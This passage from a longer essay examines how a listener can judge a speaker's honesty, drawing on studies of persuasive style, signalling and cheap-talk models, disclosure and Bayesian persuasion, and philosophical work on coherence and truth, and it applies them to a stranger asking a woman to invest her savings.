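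Even that ratio concerns the accused, and it reveals almost nothing about the honesty of an advocate who would have argued for guilt in any case, since he is no more honest when the accused turns out to be guilty. The view is strongest here, because evidence that a claim is true helps to show that the speaker is honest only if he would have been less willing to make the claim had it been false.

Yudkowsky warns against using this as an excuse to ignore unwelcome arguments. If the cleverest arguer in the world points out that the sun is shining, it is still probably daytime. Someone who already knows the best arguments on both sides has no reason to imagine hidden facts whenever an opponent speaks, and the facts the opponent mentions still count. He recommends suspicion only for people who are hearing about a subject for the first time and from one side, as the woman is during the stranger's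 pitch.

Selection and invention can also work together. An advocate might be willing to lie about the clues to a listener who thinks he is reporting all 20. If he says that all 20 point to guilt, he describes a result that would occur in only about one in 27,000 cases even if the accused were guilty. It is safer to say that fourteen point to guilt and admit that six do not. The odds of guilt still come out at 26 to 1, and about one guilty man in eight would produce exactly that result. The stranger volunteered the risks of his fund, perhaps because he is honest, or perhaps because he knows that people distrust a perfect story.

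### Sincerity as a style

Listeners judge a speaker by his manner as well as his evidence, including whether he talks fluently, sounds confident, gives details and uses plain words. A deceiver can practise all of these. Giving details is the riskiest, because a listener could check them.

Philosophers who study argument have asked whether someone who doesn't believe his own case is really arguing. Dalla Rosa and Mancini (2024), in *Sincere and Insincere Arguing*, say that he is, just as someone who makes a promise he doesn't intend to keep has still made a promise. On their account, a person argues sincerely if he accepts his premises and conclusion and thinks the premises justify the conclusion, regardless of how good the argument is. Two people could therefore give the same speech word for word, one sincerely and one not, so no argument can guarantee that its speaker is sincere. Good arguments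 could still be less common among insincere speakers than among sincere ones.

In *The Doctor Fox Lecture* (1973), Naftulin, Ware and Donnelly described a hoax that tested how far a speaker's manner can win over an audience. They hired an actor, introduced him as Dr. Myron L. Fox, with impressive credentials, and had him lecture on game theory and the education of physicians. They had coached him to use double talk, invented words and contradictions in both the lecture and the question period. The 55 psychiatrists, psychologists, social workers and other educators who saw him in person or on video gave him mostly favourable ratings. This is striking because the audiences were educated and the first of them could ask questions. But no comparison group heard a real expert lecture, so the study shows only that a speaker can do well without substance, not whether he does as well as a good speaker.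 The credentials may also have mattered as much as the delivery.

In the first experiment in *Appearances Can Be Deceiving* (Carpenter, Wilford, Kornell and colleagues, 2013), 42 students watched one of two short videos in which the same speaker gave the same explanation of why calico cats are almost always female. In one, the speaker stood upright, kept eye contact and talked smoothly. In the other, the speaker hunched over notes and talked haltingly. Students who saw the fluent version predicted that they would remember 48% of the explanation, and students who saw the halting version predicted 25%. The two groups actually remembered about 25% and 22%, respectively. The experiment measured how much students thought they had learned, not whether they trusted the speaker. Still, it suggests that listeners who feel they understand an explanation may be reacting partly to the delivery.

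*On the Reception and Detection of Pseudo-Profound Bullshit* (Pennycook, Cheyne, Barr and colleagues, 2015) reports a study in which 280 undergraduates rated how profound they found ten sentences that had no intended meaning. The sentences came from websites that string together vague, impressive words at random. One was "Wholeness quiets infinite phenomena." On a scale from 1 (not at all profound) to 5 (very profound), the average rating was 2.6, between "somewhat profound" and "fairly profound". Students who called a sentence profound did not necessarily believe it, and were even less likely to act on it. They may also have assumed that anyone who showed them a sentence meant something by it. But listeners usually make the same assumption in ordinary life, and a deceiver can take advantage of it.

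All three studies suggest that style alone can improve an audience's impression. None shows that dishonest people have more style than honest people. Showing that would require comparing speakers on the true and false sides of the same question.

Many people distrust polished speakers and trust blunt ones instead. Markovits (2008), in *The Politics of Sincerity*, argues that bluntness is itself a rhetorical style. American broadcasters use it as a selling point. CNN's Headline News, for example, took out a full-page newspaper advertisement to announce that its host Glenn Beck "says it like he means it". Markovits calls the extreme form hyper-sincerity, in which the speaker claims to use no rhetoric and simply to describe the world as it is. But he has chosen his plain words just as another speaker chooses ornate ones, and Markovits notes, citing Machiavelli, that plain language has long been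 the hallmark of people who profess to be sincere. The style also protects him from questions, because anyone who publicly doubts such a frank person looks hostile.

Her counterexample is a group called Billionaires for Bush. In 2004 its members stood outside a Republican fundraiser in New York in top hats and fake furs, chanted in support of the president and held up signs such as "Leave no billionaire behind!" They did not believe their slogans, and they wanted people to see through the act and conclude that the president's policies favoured the rich. Theatrical speakers can therefore say things they don't mean without trying to leave anyone with a false belief. Speaking plainly also doesn't rule out deception.

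Markovits is writing about democratic debate and doesn't try to measure how often plain speakers lie. Plain speech could even be evidence of honesty for a while. Suppose 60% of honest speakers and 20% of dishonest ones talk plainly. Plain speech then has a likelihood ratio of 3 in favour of honesty. But once dishonest speakers notice that it works, they have a reason to copy it, and once 60% of them talk plainly, the ratio is 1. Any sign of honesty that is easy to copy has the same problem. Markovits draws on the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas for a better test. On his account, a speaker can defend a factual claim by giving reasons, but reasons can't establish that he is sincere. He has to show that by behaving consistently, or other people have to vouch for him.

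### Refusing arguments one cannot answer

If false arguments can be as convincing as true ones, a listener might decide to stop letting arguments convince them. Scott Alexander defends this policy for some subjects in his essay *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, reposted on Slate Star Codex in 2019. "Learned helplessness" is a psychological term for giving up after repeated failure. When he was young, Alexander read Immanuel Velikovsky's pseudohistory *Ages in Chaos* and found it so convincing that he could hardly be bothered to look for rebuttals. When he did read them, he felt stupid for having believed Velikovsky. He then read the replies to the rebuttals, which convinced him too, and this went on for several more rounds.

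Alexander stopped being convinced when he read other cranks. Several seemed to have overwhelming evidence, but their theories were incompatible. Noah's Flood could not be a memory of all four of the events they proposed, which were the fall of Atlantis, a change in the Earth's orbit, the loss of an Ice Age civilization and a meteor strike that caused giant waves. If four incompatible theories all convince someone, at least three of them are false. This gave Alexander a rough way to estimate how often false arguments persuade him, which is the half of the likelihood ratio that people seldom know. He concluded that he could not judge arguments about ancient history and decided to believe the professors. He points out that this is correct under probability theory, because if a false argument sounds as convincing as a true one, he should keep the belief he started with.

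His sample was not a fair one, since he had picked some of the most gifted writers in a field full of bad theories. He usually trusts his own reasoning, and sets it aside mainly for notoriously deceptive arguments in fields he knows little about. But he thinks that people less practised in argument should be more cautious than he is, because politicians, dishonest businessmen and smooth-talking partners could otherwise talk them into anything. If the woman with the savings follows this advice, she can tell the stranger that his case is excellent and that she can't find anything wrong with it, and still keep her money.

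Alexander admits that the policy has a serious drawback, because people who reject all surprising arguments also reject the good ones. People who never learn to distrust arguments are more likely to become terrorists or followers of Velikovsky, but they are also the only ones who can discover that something everybody believes is wrong and persuade others to consider it.

Alexander first published the essay under the name Yvain, and readers on the forum LessWrong raised this objection and several others. One said that being unwilling to take ideas seriously was a terrible idea, and that the essay skipped the real problem of how to filter good ideas from bad. Another thought that people should accept arguments they understand but not arguments they merely can't answer. That reader expected to be able to refute false arguments even from much cleverer people, as long as those people could not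 fabricate evidence. A deceiver, however, may fabricate evidence. A third reader believed in plate tectonics but had never looked up the evidence, and saw a good chance of losing a debate to someone who thinks the Earth is shrinking. Honest people with true beliefs may often argue badly because nobody has ever asked them to defend those beliefs.

Deciding which arguments to refuse is also hard. On his later blog, Astral Codex Ten, Alexander describes a claim that impressive studies supported at first. Some of these turned out to be flawed or fraudulent, better studies went against the claim, and experts slowly changed their minds. He could find no moment when it stopped being a plausible scientific theory and became a conspiracy theory. A listener who refuses only disreputable arguments has to decide when such a claim has become disreputable, and she may have to decide before the experts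 do.

Refusing to be moved by clever arguments also favours whatever the listener already believes. A saver who followed this policy would have been safe from Madoff if she had never invested with him, but if he already had her savings, she would have ignored Markopolos's argument that he was a fraud.

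## The view that it depends on what lying costs

Plain speech stops being evidence of honesty once dishonest speakers copy it, which they do because it takes no effort or money. According to the third view, something a speaker says or does is evidence that he is honest only if a dishonest speaker would have found it harder or more expensive to do the same. Economists have worked out the details in mathematical models.

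### Signals that cost the dishonest more

In *Job Market Signaling*, Spence (1973) asked how an employer can tell good workers from poor ones before hiring them. Every applicant has a reason to claim to be good, so the employer looks at something else, such as education. In Spence's example, a weaker worker is worth 1 to the employer and a stronger worker is worth 2. Schooling doesn't make anyone more productive, but an amount y of it costs a weaker worker y in money, time and effort, and costs a stronger worker half as much.

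Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone with at least a certain amount of schooling, y*, and 1 to everyone else. Any worker who qualifies for the higher wage gains 1. The weaker workers will not bother if y* is more than 1, and the stronger ones will if half of y* is less than 1. The employer can therefore tell them apart whenever y* is between 1 and 2. If schooling cost both groups the same, they would all make the same choice, and the employer would learn nothing from it. With honest and dishonest speakers in place of strong and weak workers, the condition is:

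cost to an honest speaker < gain from being believed < cost to a dishonest speaker

Signals can be wasteful even when they work. If y* is 1.5, a strong worker pays 0.75 for schooling and is left with 1.25. If half the workers were strong and nobody could signal, the employer would pay everyone the average, 1.5, and both groups would be better off.

The woman with the savings has a harder problem than the employer, because a dishonest manager gains more from her trust than an honest one does. Suppose she has $100,000. An honest manager would earn $5,000 in fees from her, and a thief would take everything. If an impressive office costs $10,000 per client to run, the thief can afford one and the honest manager can't, so the office is evidence of dishonesty. An offer to let an independent bank hold the money, so that the manager can invest it but never withdraw it, is evidence of honesty, because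 it might cost the honest manager $500 in bank charges but would cost the thief the whole $100,000.

A persuasive argument can be a signal too. According to the first view, a false case is harder to build than a true one, but Spence's condition requires more. If an honest manager needs a day to prepare his pitch and a thief needs a month, the thief will still prepare it, because $100,000 is well worth a month's work. The pitch is evidence of honesty only if many thieves would give up or prepare it badly.

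A liar can also suffer later, through a fine, a prison sentence or a lost reputation. If a thief expects a 10% chance of punishment, the punishment has to be worse for him than losing $1 million to outweigh a gain of $100,000. A liar who underestimates the risk, as Yudkowsky thinks liars do, may lie anyway, because only the risk he expects can deter him.

### Cheap talk

Economists call a statement cheap talk if the speaker can make it without any direct loss and the listener cannot verify it. "I will give your money back" is often cheap talk, as are many things that people and AI systems say about their own intentions. A liar can say them as easily as an honest speaker, so Spence's condition fails. Cheap talk can still carry some information if the speaker and the listener want similar things, as Crawford and Sobel (1982) showed in *Strategic Information Transmission*.

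Suppose an adviser knows what percentage of her savings a client should put into stocks. Before he speaks, she thinks every figure from 0 to 100 is equally likely. His commission makes him want her to invest 10 percentage points more than is best for her, and she knows this. If she believed his exact figures, he would overstate the best figure by 10 points. If she then subtracted 10 points, he would overstate it by 20, so she can't trust any exact figure he gives.

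But she can trust him to say "low" or "high", if they both understand "low" to mean below 30%. She then invests the middle of the range he names, which is 15% for "low" and 65% for "high". If the right figure is 20%, he would like her to invest 30%, which is closer to 15% than to 65%, so he truthfully says "low". If the right figure is 40%, he would like 50%, so he truthfully says "high". The line has to be at 30% because an adviser who knows that 30% is right would like 40%, which is 25 points from both 15% and 65%.

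Kartik (2008), in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, sets out the version of the model that yields these figures. If the adviser wants only 5 points more than is best for her, he can credibly distinguish three ranges, and if he wants 1 point more, he can distinguish seven. If he wants 25 points more or above, nothing he says tells her anything. (Kono and Kandori (2021) found mistakes in the original proof that such arrangements exist, but confirmed that the theorem is correct.)

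The adviser tells the truth here because it suits him, so his truthfulness is no evidence about his character. He might lie if his commission went up. A thief wants all the client's money whatever the truth is, so his interests are as far from hers as they can be. He will say whatever an honest manager would say, so the likelihood ratio for those words is 1. The second view reaches the same conclusion from the deceiver's skill, but in this model the thief needs no skill, because anyone can say the words.

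### Why silence is bad news

The results change if the speaker can stay silent but cannot lie, perhaps because the law punishes false statements severely or because the listener can easily check them. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, used the example of a seller who knows how many apples, from 0 to 100, are in each of his boxes. He can print the number on the box or leave it off, but he can't print a false one.

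Suppose every number of apples is equally likely and buyers at first assume a box without a label holds the average number, 50. A seller whose box holds more than 50 will then label it to get a better price. The boxes without labels now hold 50 at most, so buyers expect 25 apples in each. That gives sellers with more than 25 a reason to label their boxes, and buyers lower their estimate again. This process, which economists call unravelling, stops only when the boxes without labels are all empty.

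Vague labels don't help the seller. Grossman points out that buyers will take "at least six apples" to mean exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said "at least seven". He finds it remarkable that this happens even if there is only one seller and he will never see his customers again.

Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proved a similar result for a salesman who knows several facts about his product and can report or conceal each of them. Because the salesman can always reveal everything, buyers never end up with a lower opinion of his product than full disclosure would give them. Rational buyers also don't overrate products on average, so if they underrate none, they can't overrate any. Buyers therefore learn everything that matters to their decision.

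If an honest manager could easily prove that the woman's money would be in the bank, and the stranger gives her an excellent argument instead, she should trust him less. If he were honest, he could have given her the proof.

The result depends on strong assumptions, including that facts are easy to state and check. Grossman's example is a doctor who would have to put a patient through four years of medical school to explain what he has contributed to the study of ulcers. He can more easily say he is the best ulcer doctor in the world, but nobody can verify that. Sometimes a guarantee can take the place of the facts. A buyer may not be able to judge how well a car is built, but she can see whether it breaks down, so a seller who knows it is well made can promise to pay if it does.

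The listener must also have time to take in all the facts. Milgrom considered a buyer who can take in only some of them. The salesman then reports the most favourable ones. The buyer isn't fooled, because she assumes that the others are no better than the worst he reported, but she no longer learns everything.

The assumption that fails most often is probably that the listener can tell what information the speaker has. In Milgrom's main model, the buyer can verify even the statement "I have reported everything I know." Suppose instead that half of the apple sellers have never counted their apples, and buyers can't tell which ones. A seller may then leave a box unlabeled because he doesn't know the number. Buyers will expect about 41 apples in a box without a label, and every seller who has counted fewer than 41 will keep quiet and pass for one who hasn't counted. Similarly, when the woman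 asks about a risk and the stranger says that he hasn't looked into it, she can't tell whether he is hiding what he found.

### Lies that cost something

Most lies are possible but have drawbacks for the liar. A taxpayer who lies risks an audit, a manager who wants to report higher profits has to spend time falsifying the accounts, and many people dislike lying. Kartik models a speaker who wants the listener to think more highly of him than he deserves, and for whom bigger lies have bigger drawbacks. In the model, almost every speaker exaggerates, and listeners allow for it.

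For example, suppose that products deserve scores from 0 to 100, and that each seller wants the buyer to rate his product 50 points too high. If lying did not hurt the seller, the buyer would learn nothing from his claims. Suppose instead that a lie of 20 points hurts him as much as a rating 20 points away from the one he wants, and likewise for lies of other sizes. In Kartik's solution, a seller whose product deserves 18 claims 50, and the lie hurts him even though the buyer correctly infers that the product deserves 18. But if he truthfully claimed 18, she would assume that he was exaggerating as usual and rate the product at about 3.

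Sellers whose products deserve more than about 39 all claim 100. The buyer can't tell them apart, so she rates them all at about 70. The strongest claim is therefore the least informative, because both the best sellers and fairly mediocre ones make it. As the cost of lying rises, fewer sellers claim 100 and claims get closer to the truth. As it falls, more sellers claim 100, until all of them do.

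This model makes it hard to say who is honest. A seller who claims 50 and expects the buyer to take that to mean 18 isn't saying what he believes, but he isn't creating a false belief either. The same may be true of people who write job references, if every reader expects praise.

Kartik also describes a 2007 model by Chen in which some speakers always tell the truth. A simpler example of the same kind shows that hearing a claim can raise a listener's trust in the claim while lowering her trust in the speaker. Suppose that 80% of fund managers always tell the truth about their funds, that the other 20% always say their funds are good, and that half of the funds in each group really are good. Out of 100 managers, 60 will say that their funds are good: 40 truthful managers with good funds, 10 liars with good funds and 10 liars with bad ones. When a manager tells the woman that his fund is good,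 her confidence in the fund should rise from 50% to 83%, because 50 of the 60 funds are good. But her confidence that he is truthful should fall from 80% to 67%, because only 40 of the 60 managers are truthful. A manager who admits that his fund is bad is certainly truthful.

### Honest reports that persuade

Frechette (2017) sorts models of communication by whether the listener can verify the speaker's statements and whether the speaker can commit in advance to a way of reporting. Cheap talk allows neither. In the apple example, the listener can verify the speaker's statements, but the speaker has made no commitment. Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, studied a speaker who commits completely, so that his reports are always truthful, and found that he can still often persuade a rational listener to do what he wants.

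Their main example is a prosecutor who wants as many convictions as possible. He and the judge both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The judge considers convicting an innocent defendant as bad as acquitting a guilty one, so she convicts if she thinks the chance of guilt is at least 50%. The prosecutor chooses how to investigate, for example which witnesses to call and which forensic tests to order. The judge knows what he chose, and the law requires him to report the full result.

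Out of 100 defendants, 30 are guilty and 70 are innocent. With no investigation, the judge acquits everyone, because a 30% chance of guilt is too low to convict. If an investigation always revealed the truth, she would convict the 30 guilty defendants. But the prosecutor can get more convictions with a less accurate test, such as one that incriminates all 30 guilty defendants and 30 of the 70 innocent ones. Half of the 60 defendants it incriminates are guilty, which is just enough for the judge to convict them all. The test clears the other 40, who are all innocent. The prosecutor wins 60% of his cases, although everyone knows that only 30% of the defendants are guilty.

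To find the best test, let x be the share of innocent defendants that it incriminates. A defendant it incriminates is guilty with probability 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7x), and the judge convicts if this is at least 0.5. The largest x that meets this condition is 3/7, which gives a conviction rate of 0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7, or 60%.

No test could win the prosecutor more than 60% of cases. A rational judge doesn't expect evidence to move her belief in a particular direction, so her beliefs after seeing the result must average the 30% she started with. She convicts only when her belief reaches 50%, and if that happened in more than 60% of cases, the average would be above 30%. The best test raises her belief to exactly 50% in 60% of cases and lowers it to zero in the rest. Kamenica and Gentzkow also prove that the prosecutor couldn't do better against a rational judge with any other form of communication, even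 if he could lie or conceal evidence. So if a liar wins more than 60% of such cases, the judge must be making mistakes.

The prosecutor is honest by the ordinary definition. He reports every result truthfully, and the judge's 50% is the right belief given her evidence. An equally honest investigator who only wanted the truth would choose the accurate test and win half as many convictions. They differ in persuasiveness because they want different things.

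The judge gains nothing from the prosecutor's reports. If she acquitted everyone, she would free 30 guilty defendants in every 100 cases. With his reports she convicts 30 innocent defendants instead, so she makes just as many mistakes. She could make fewer only with a better test, since she already knows why he chose this one and being more suspicious wouldn't help.

The prosecutor makes his choice before anyone knows the result and hides nothing afterwards, unlike the advocate who sees 20 clues and reports only the helpful ones. Kamenica and Gentzkow say that tobacco companies can do something similar when they pay outside researchers to study the effects of smoking, because they can limit how precise the studies are. The stranger could give the woman a genuine report from a real auditor whom he had asked only to check that the figures add up.

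The 60% figure depends on how sure the judge must be to convict. If she convicted only when she was 90% sure, the prosecutor could win at most about 33% of cases. Robertson studied judges who mind convicting an innocent person more than freeing a guilty one, and found that even an extreme aversion leaves the prosecutor some advantage, as long as he doesn't underestimate that aversion. The prosecutor also needs to know how many defendants are guilty. In *Data-Driven Persuasion* (2025), he knows only that the court convicts 40% of them. If the judge convicts whenever she is at least 50% sure, anywhere from 20% to 70% of defendants could be guilty, which makes it much harder to design the best test.

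### Listeners who are too trusting

All of these models assume that the listener understands the speaker's motives and draws correct conclusions from them. In his review of Bayesian persuasion, Kamenica (2019) writes that the theory is about people who understand how the information they receive was produced. A naive listener would take the apple seller's silence to mean nothing and the exaggerated claim of 50 to mean 50. The speaker could then deceive her, although he can't, on average, deceive a rational listener.

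Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested unravelling in an experiment where one player had private information and could disclose it to another, who then had to act. Players revealed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, whereas the theory predicts that silence is worthwhile only for players with the worst possible news. They withheld more when they expected to gain more from silence, and their expectations about the other players were accurate on average. Many of the players who had to act were not suspicious enough of silence unless they had repeated feedback. A VoxEU column citing an earlier version of the experiment concludes that policymakers should help customers understand what silence means.

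Other experiments suggest that speakers also depart from the theory, by being more honest than it predicts. Kartik cites several in which people seem reluctant to lie even though they would face no penalty for it, and he notes that they often convey more information than the cheap talk model predicts. A trusting listener is therefore right more often than the model implies. But this helps least when the speaker isn't reluctant to lie, and the woman can't tell from the stranger's words whether he is.

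Someone deciding whether to hand a stranger her life savings also has little chance to learn from experience. Spence's employer hires many people and later finds out how good they were, so he can correct mistaken beliefs about education. She may make her decision only once, and if the stranger is a thief, she may not find out until the money is gone.

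## Whether a coherent story is likely to be a true one

A fraudster who has invented ten years of investment returns can make his figures, explanations and account of the risks all agree. Many listeners will take that agreement as a reason to believe him. Philosophers use the word "coherence" for how well a set of claims fit together and support one another, and they disagree about whether greater coherence makes the claims more likely to be true. Their usual example involves several witnesses, and much of what they have learned from it does not apply to a single speaker.

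### Witnesses who agree

In 1946, the American philosopher C. I. Lewis gave the example of several witnesses, none of them very reliable, who independently tell the same story. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification*, Lewis thought that each report alone might do little to confirm the story, but that their agreement could make it highly probable. False witnesses could tell any of a very large number of stories, so two of them are very unlikely to tell the same one by chance.

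Suppose a claim has a 10% chance of being true, and each witness is three times as likely to report it if it is true as if it is false. The odds start at 1 to 9. One report raises them to 3 to 9, or a 25% chance, and a second independent report raises them to 9 to 9, or 50%. A third raises the chance to 75% and a fourth to 90%, even though all four witnesses are equally reliable.

If the second witness merely copied the first, he would have said the same thing whether or not it was true, so the probability stays at 25%. Suppose instead that he copies the first witness only half the time, and that each witness alone would report the claim 60% of the time if it is true and 20% if it is false. Their two reports then raise the probability to about 31%. In *What Is the Problem of Coherence and Truth?*, Olsson (2002) makes the general point that a slight influence of one report on another weakens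 the effect of agreement without removing it. Agreement among several copies of one AI model may likewise be weaker evidence than agreement among independent sources.

Witnesses can fail to be independent even if they have never met. In *Solving the Riddle of Coherence*, Bovens and Hartmann (2003) imagine a murder case in which one source says the killer wore a butler's jacket, another that he used a kitchen knife, and a third that the butler was having an affair with the victim's wife. But perhaps all three sources saw only the jacket, and two of them guessed the rest from it. In that case the detective has only one observation, however well the three reports fit together.

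Laurence BonJour, another American philosopher, used Lewis's witnesses in 1985 to defend the theory that coherence is what justifies people's beliefs. He went further than Lewis and claimed that the witnesses need no credibility of their own, as long as they are independent. Michael Huemer and later Olsson proved this wrong under the standard definition of independence. On that definition, one report doesn't affect the chance of another once we know whether the claim is true. If each report is just as likely when the claim is false as when it is true, so is any number of them together. In the example, the odds stay at 1 to 9 however many such witnesses agree.

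William Roche has defended BonJour with a different reading, on which a witness lacks credibility if his report leaves the claim 50% likely to be true. But a report that raises a claim's probability from 10% to 50% is strong evidence, and a second one like it would raise the probability to 90%. BonJour gradually moved away from his own theory.

### Adding a claim that explains the others

Peter Klein and Ted Warfield raised a different objection in 1994, with a detective story that Olsson retells. A detective has good evidence that a man named Dunnit committed a murder, including several credible witnesses who say they saw him do it. But another credible witness says she saw him two hundred miles away at the time. The detective then finds evidence that Dunnit has an identical twin, whom this witness mistook for him. Adding the twin makes the detective's beliefs fit together better, but it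 also makes them less likely to all be true, because one more belief could be false. If the original beliefs have a 60% chance of all being true, and the twin is 90% likely if they are, the larger set has a 54% chance of all being true. Klein and Warfield concluded that coherence does not lead to truth.

In *On Behalf of the Coherentist*, Merricks (1995) replied that adding the twin makes none of the detective's earlier beliefs less likely. Luc Bovens and Olsson also objected that Klein and Warfield compared the claims as if nobody had reported them, when the detective should work out how likely they are given the reports he has received. A larger set of reported claims can then be more probable than a smaller one.

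The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the dispute with three reports about an animal called Tweety. Jane says that Tweety is a bird, Carl says that Tweety can't fly, and Rick says that Tweety is a penguin. Suppose Tweety is one of 100 animals in a zoo, which has 48 flying birds, one ostrich, one penguin and 50 flightless animals that aren't birds. Suppose also that each person is ten times as likely to make their report if it is true as if it is false. Before anyone speaks, there is a 2% chance that Jane's and Carl's claims are both true, and a 1% chance that all three claims are true. After Jane and Carl speak, the chance that both are right is 17%. If Rick then makes his report independently of them, the chance that all three are right is 48%.

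But suppose Rick will say whatever makes the story coherent. He would then have said "penguin" whatever Tweety was, so his report is no evidence. The story is as coherent as before, but the chance that all three claims are true is only about 8%.

A speaker who explains away an awkward fact in his own story may be doing what this second Rick does. If the woman asks why the stranger's fund kept growing while the market fell, he can answer that he sold his shares just in time. This makes his story more coherent, but unless she has a reason to believe the answer other than its usefulness to him, the story with the answer is less likely to be true than the story without it.

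### What the impossibility results prove

More coherence does not always make a set of claims more likely to be true, even when the witnesses are independent and somewhat reliable and everything else is equal. Bovens and Hartmann published a proof of this in 2003, and Olsson published a different one in 2005.

Bovens and Hartmann (2006), in *An Impossibility Result for Coherence Rankings*, consider several witnesses who each report a different claim. All of them are equally reliable, and each one's report depends only on whether his own claim is true. For n claims, the probability that they are all true, given the reports, is

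a₀ / (a₀ + a₁x + a₂x² + … + aₙxⁿ)

Here a₀ is the probability, before anyone reports, that all the claims are true, a₁ that exactly one is false, and so on. The number x is the chance that a witness makes his report if it is false, divided by the chance that he makes it if it is true. It is 0 for perfect witnesses and 1 for witnesses who answer at random.

Their counterexample compares two stories, A and B, each made up of three claims. Each story starts with a 5% chance of being entirely true.

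| | Exactly one claim false | Exactly two false | All three false | Chance all are true if x = 0.1 | Chance all are true if x = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Story A | 30% | 10% | 55% | 61% | 17% |
| Story B | 20% | 70% | 5% | 65% | 15% |

Good witnesses, with an x of 0.1, seldom make two mistakes between them, so the main danger is that exactly one claim is false. That is more likely in story A, so story B is more likely to be true. Poor witnesses often make two mistakes, and story B has a 70% chance of exactly two false claims, so with them story A is more likely to be true. Coherence depends on how the claims relate to one another, so it can't change with the quality of the witnesses. Whichever story someone ranks as more coherent will therefore be less likely to be true than the other with one of the two groups of witnesses.

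Olsson's proof uses a simpler case, in which two witnesses say exactly the same thing. In *The Impossibility of Coherence* (2005), each witness is either completely reliable or completely unreliable, and nobody knows which. Suppose both name the same suspect from a group in which everyone is equally likely to be guilty. A reliable witness always names the culprit, and an unreliable one names somebody at random. If h is the chance that this suspect is guilty before anyone speaks, and r is the chance that a given witness is reliable, the chance that the suspect is guilty after both have named him is

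(h + r(1 − h))² / (h + r²(1 − h))

The table gives some results, along with the chance that a given witness is reliable now that the two have agreed.

| Number of suspects | Suspect guilty, if r = 10% | Suspect guilty, if r = 50% | Witness reliable, if r = 10% | Witness reliable, if r = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 60% | 90% | 11% | 60% |
| 10 | 33% | 93% | 17% | 85% |
| 100 | 60% | 99% | 55% | 98% |

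When witnesses are probably unreliable, a suspect they all name is more likely to be guilty if there were two suspects to choose from than if there were ten. When the witnesses are as likely to be reliable as not, the suspect is more likely to be guilty if there were ten.

Tomoji Shogenji proposed measuring coherence by dividing the probability that all the claims are true by the product of their separate probabilities. His measure gives 2 for two suspects and 10 for ten, because agreement on one person out of ten is more striking. This ranking is wrong when r is 10%, and the opposite ranking is wrong when r is 50%. Another measure divides the probability that all the claims are true by the probability that at least one is. It gives 1 in both cases because the witnesses agree completely, so it doesn't rank them wrongly, but it also doesn't distinguish a 33% chance of guilt from a 60% one.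 Olsson proved that every measure either ranks some cases wrongly or fails to distinguish them in this way.

Both proofs assume that coherence depends only on the probabilities of the claims and that the witnesses are independent. Olsson keeps only the witnesses' reliability fixed, while Bovens and Hartmann also keep the starting probability of the whole story fixed. Olsson points out that their example doesn't rule out a measure that counts stories A and B as equally coherent.

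Because of their own result, Bovens and Hartmann give up the idea that any two stories can be ranked by coherence. They count one story as at least as coherent as another only if its coherence would raise a listener's confidence at least as much at every level of reliability. This leaves stories A and B unranked. Huemer now rejects the standard definition of independence, and with it his own earlier proof against BonJour. Others would hold more things equal when comparing stories, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that this could eventually make coherence lead to truth by definition. It also describes computer simulations by Staffan Angere in which, for almost all the established measures, the more coherent set was usually the more probable one. The theorems allow this because they show only that no measure can make it true in every case.

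The reply most relevant to honesty comes from Olsson and Stefan Schubert, who suggest in *Reliability conducive measures of coherence* (2007) that coherence may be better evidence about the witnesses than about what they say. The table supports this, since agreement makes it steadily more likely that a witness is reliable as the number of suspects grows, whichever value r has. Schubert later proved that, for any measure of coherence, there are situations in which more coherence does not make the witnesses more likely to be reliable. An unreliable witness in this model may also be an honest person who is guessing. Still, striking agreement between independent people is often good evidence that they know what they are talking about.

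### One speaker with several claims

Ten claims from one speaker do not amount to testimony from ten witnesses, because the speaker can adjust each claim to fit the others. Bovens and Hartmann note that sources who act in unison are no different from a single source.

Lewis did apply his example to a single mind. He thought that something a woman seems to remember from the age of five may deserve little trust, but that enough such memories may become highly probable if they fit together. This is reasonable insofar as she didn't design her memories to agree, although several of them could come from one family story. But she can treat another person's claims as separate memories only if she already assumes that he is reporting what he remembers, so using his story to show that he is honest would be circular.

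Lewis wrote that coherence is no evidence of fact if someone makes up the whole set of claims as a novelist does, and he thought it absurd that unreliable witnesses could serve the truth if they "fudged their stories into agreement". Olsson adds that a good novel may be far more coherent than reality. Many coherent stories can also contradict one another, like the theories of Noah's Flood that each convinced Alexander. An honest manager and a thief can both give a consistent account of how a fund made its money.

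Coherence may still be weak evidence of honesty, because some liars contradict themselves. Suppose 90% of honest speakers tell a consistent story (the rest misremember something), as do 85% of well-prepared liars. A consistent story then has a likelihood ratio of only 1.06, so a listener who was 80% confident that the speaker was honest should become 81% confident. If the liars are unprepared and only 40% of them tell a consistent story, the ratio is 2.25 and her confidence should rise to 90%. If liars prepare so carefully that 95% of them are consistent, a consistent story is slight evidence against the speaker's honesty.

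In these examples, a contradiction is stronger evidence than a consistent story. If liars are well prepared and contradict themselves 15% of the time, against 10% for honest speakers, a contradiction lowers the listener's confidence that the speaker is honest from 80% to 73%. If liars are unprepared, it lowers her confidence to 40%. So she can reasonably take a contradiction seriously without being much reassured when she finds none. The examiners should therefore have given Madoff's contradictions more weight than they would have given a consistent story.

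### Fit with facts the speaker did not choose

A listener can also ask how well a single new claim fits what she already believes, and Bovens and Hartmann prove that the impossibility disappears in this case. The more probable her beliefs make the claim, the more confident of it she should be after hearing the report, however reliable the speaker is, as long as he is neither perfect nor useless. For example, a report that is three times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false raises the claim's probability from 10% to 25%, or from 50% to 75%.

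Checking a story against what the listener already believes helps only if her beliefs are accurate and the speaker hasn't built his story around them, as an investment fraudster does when he invents the steady returns his clients expect. The speaker has much less control over what she finds out for herself, especially from people who don't depend on him for information.

Suppose a liar's story has implications for 20 outside records, and he has made sure that 18 of them agree with it, perhaps by forging documents or by telling the truth on those points. If the listener picks five of the 20 at random, the liar passes all five checks about 55% of the time. Assuming that an honest speaker would always pass, five passed checks have a likelihood ratio of 1.8 in favor of honesty, and a listener who was 80% confident that the speaker was honest should become 88% confident. If the speaker picks the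 five records, a liar always passes too, so the ratio is 1 and the listener's confidence should stay at 80%.

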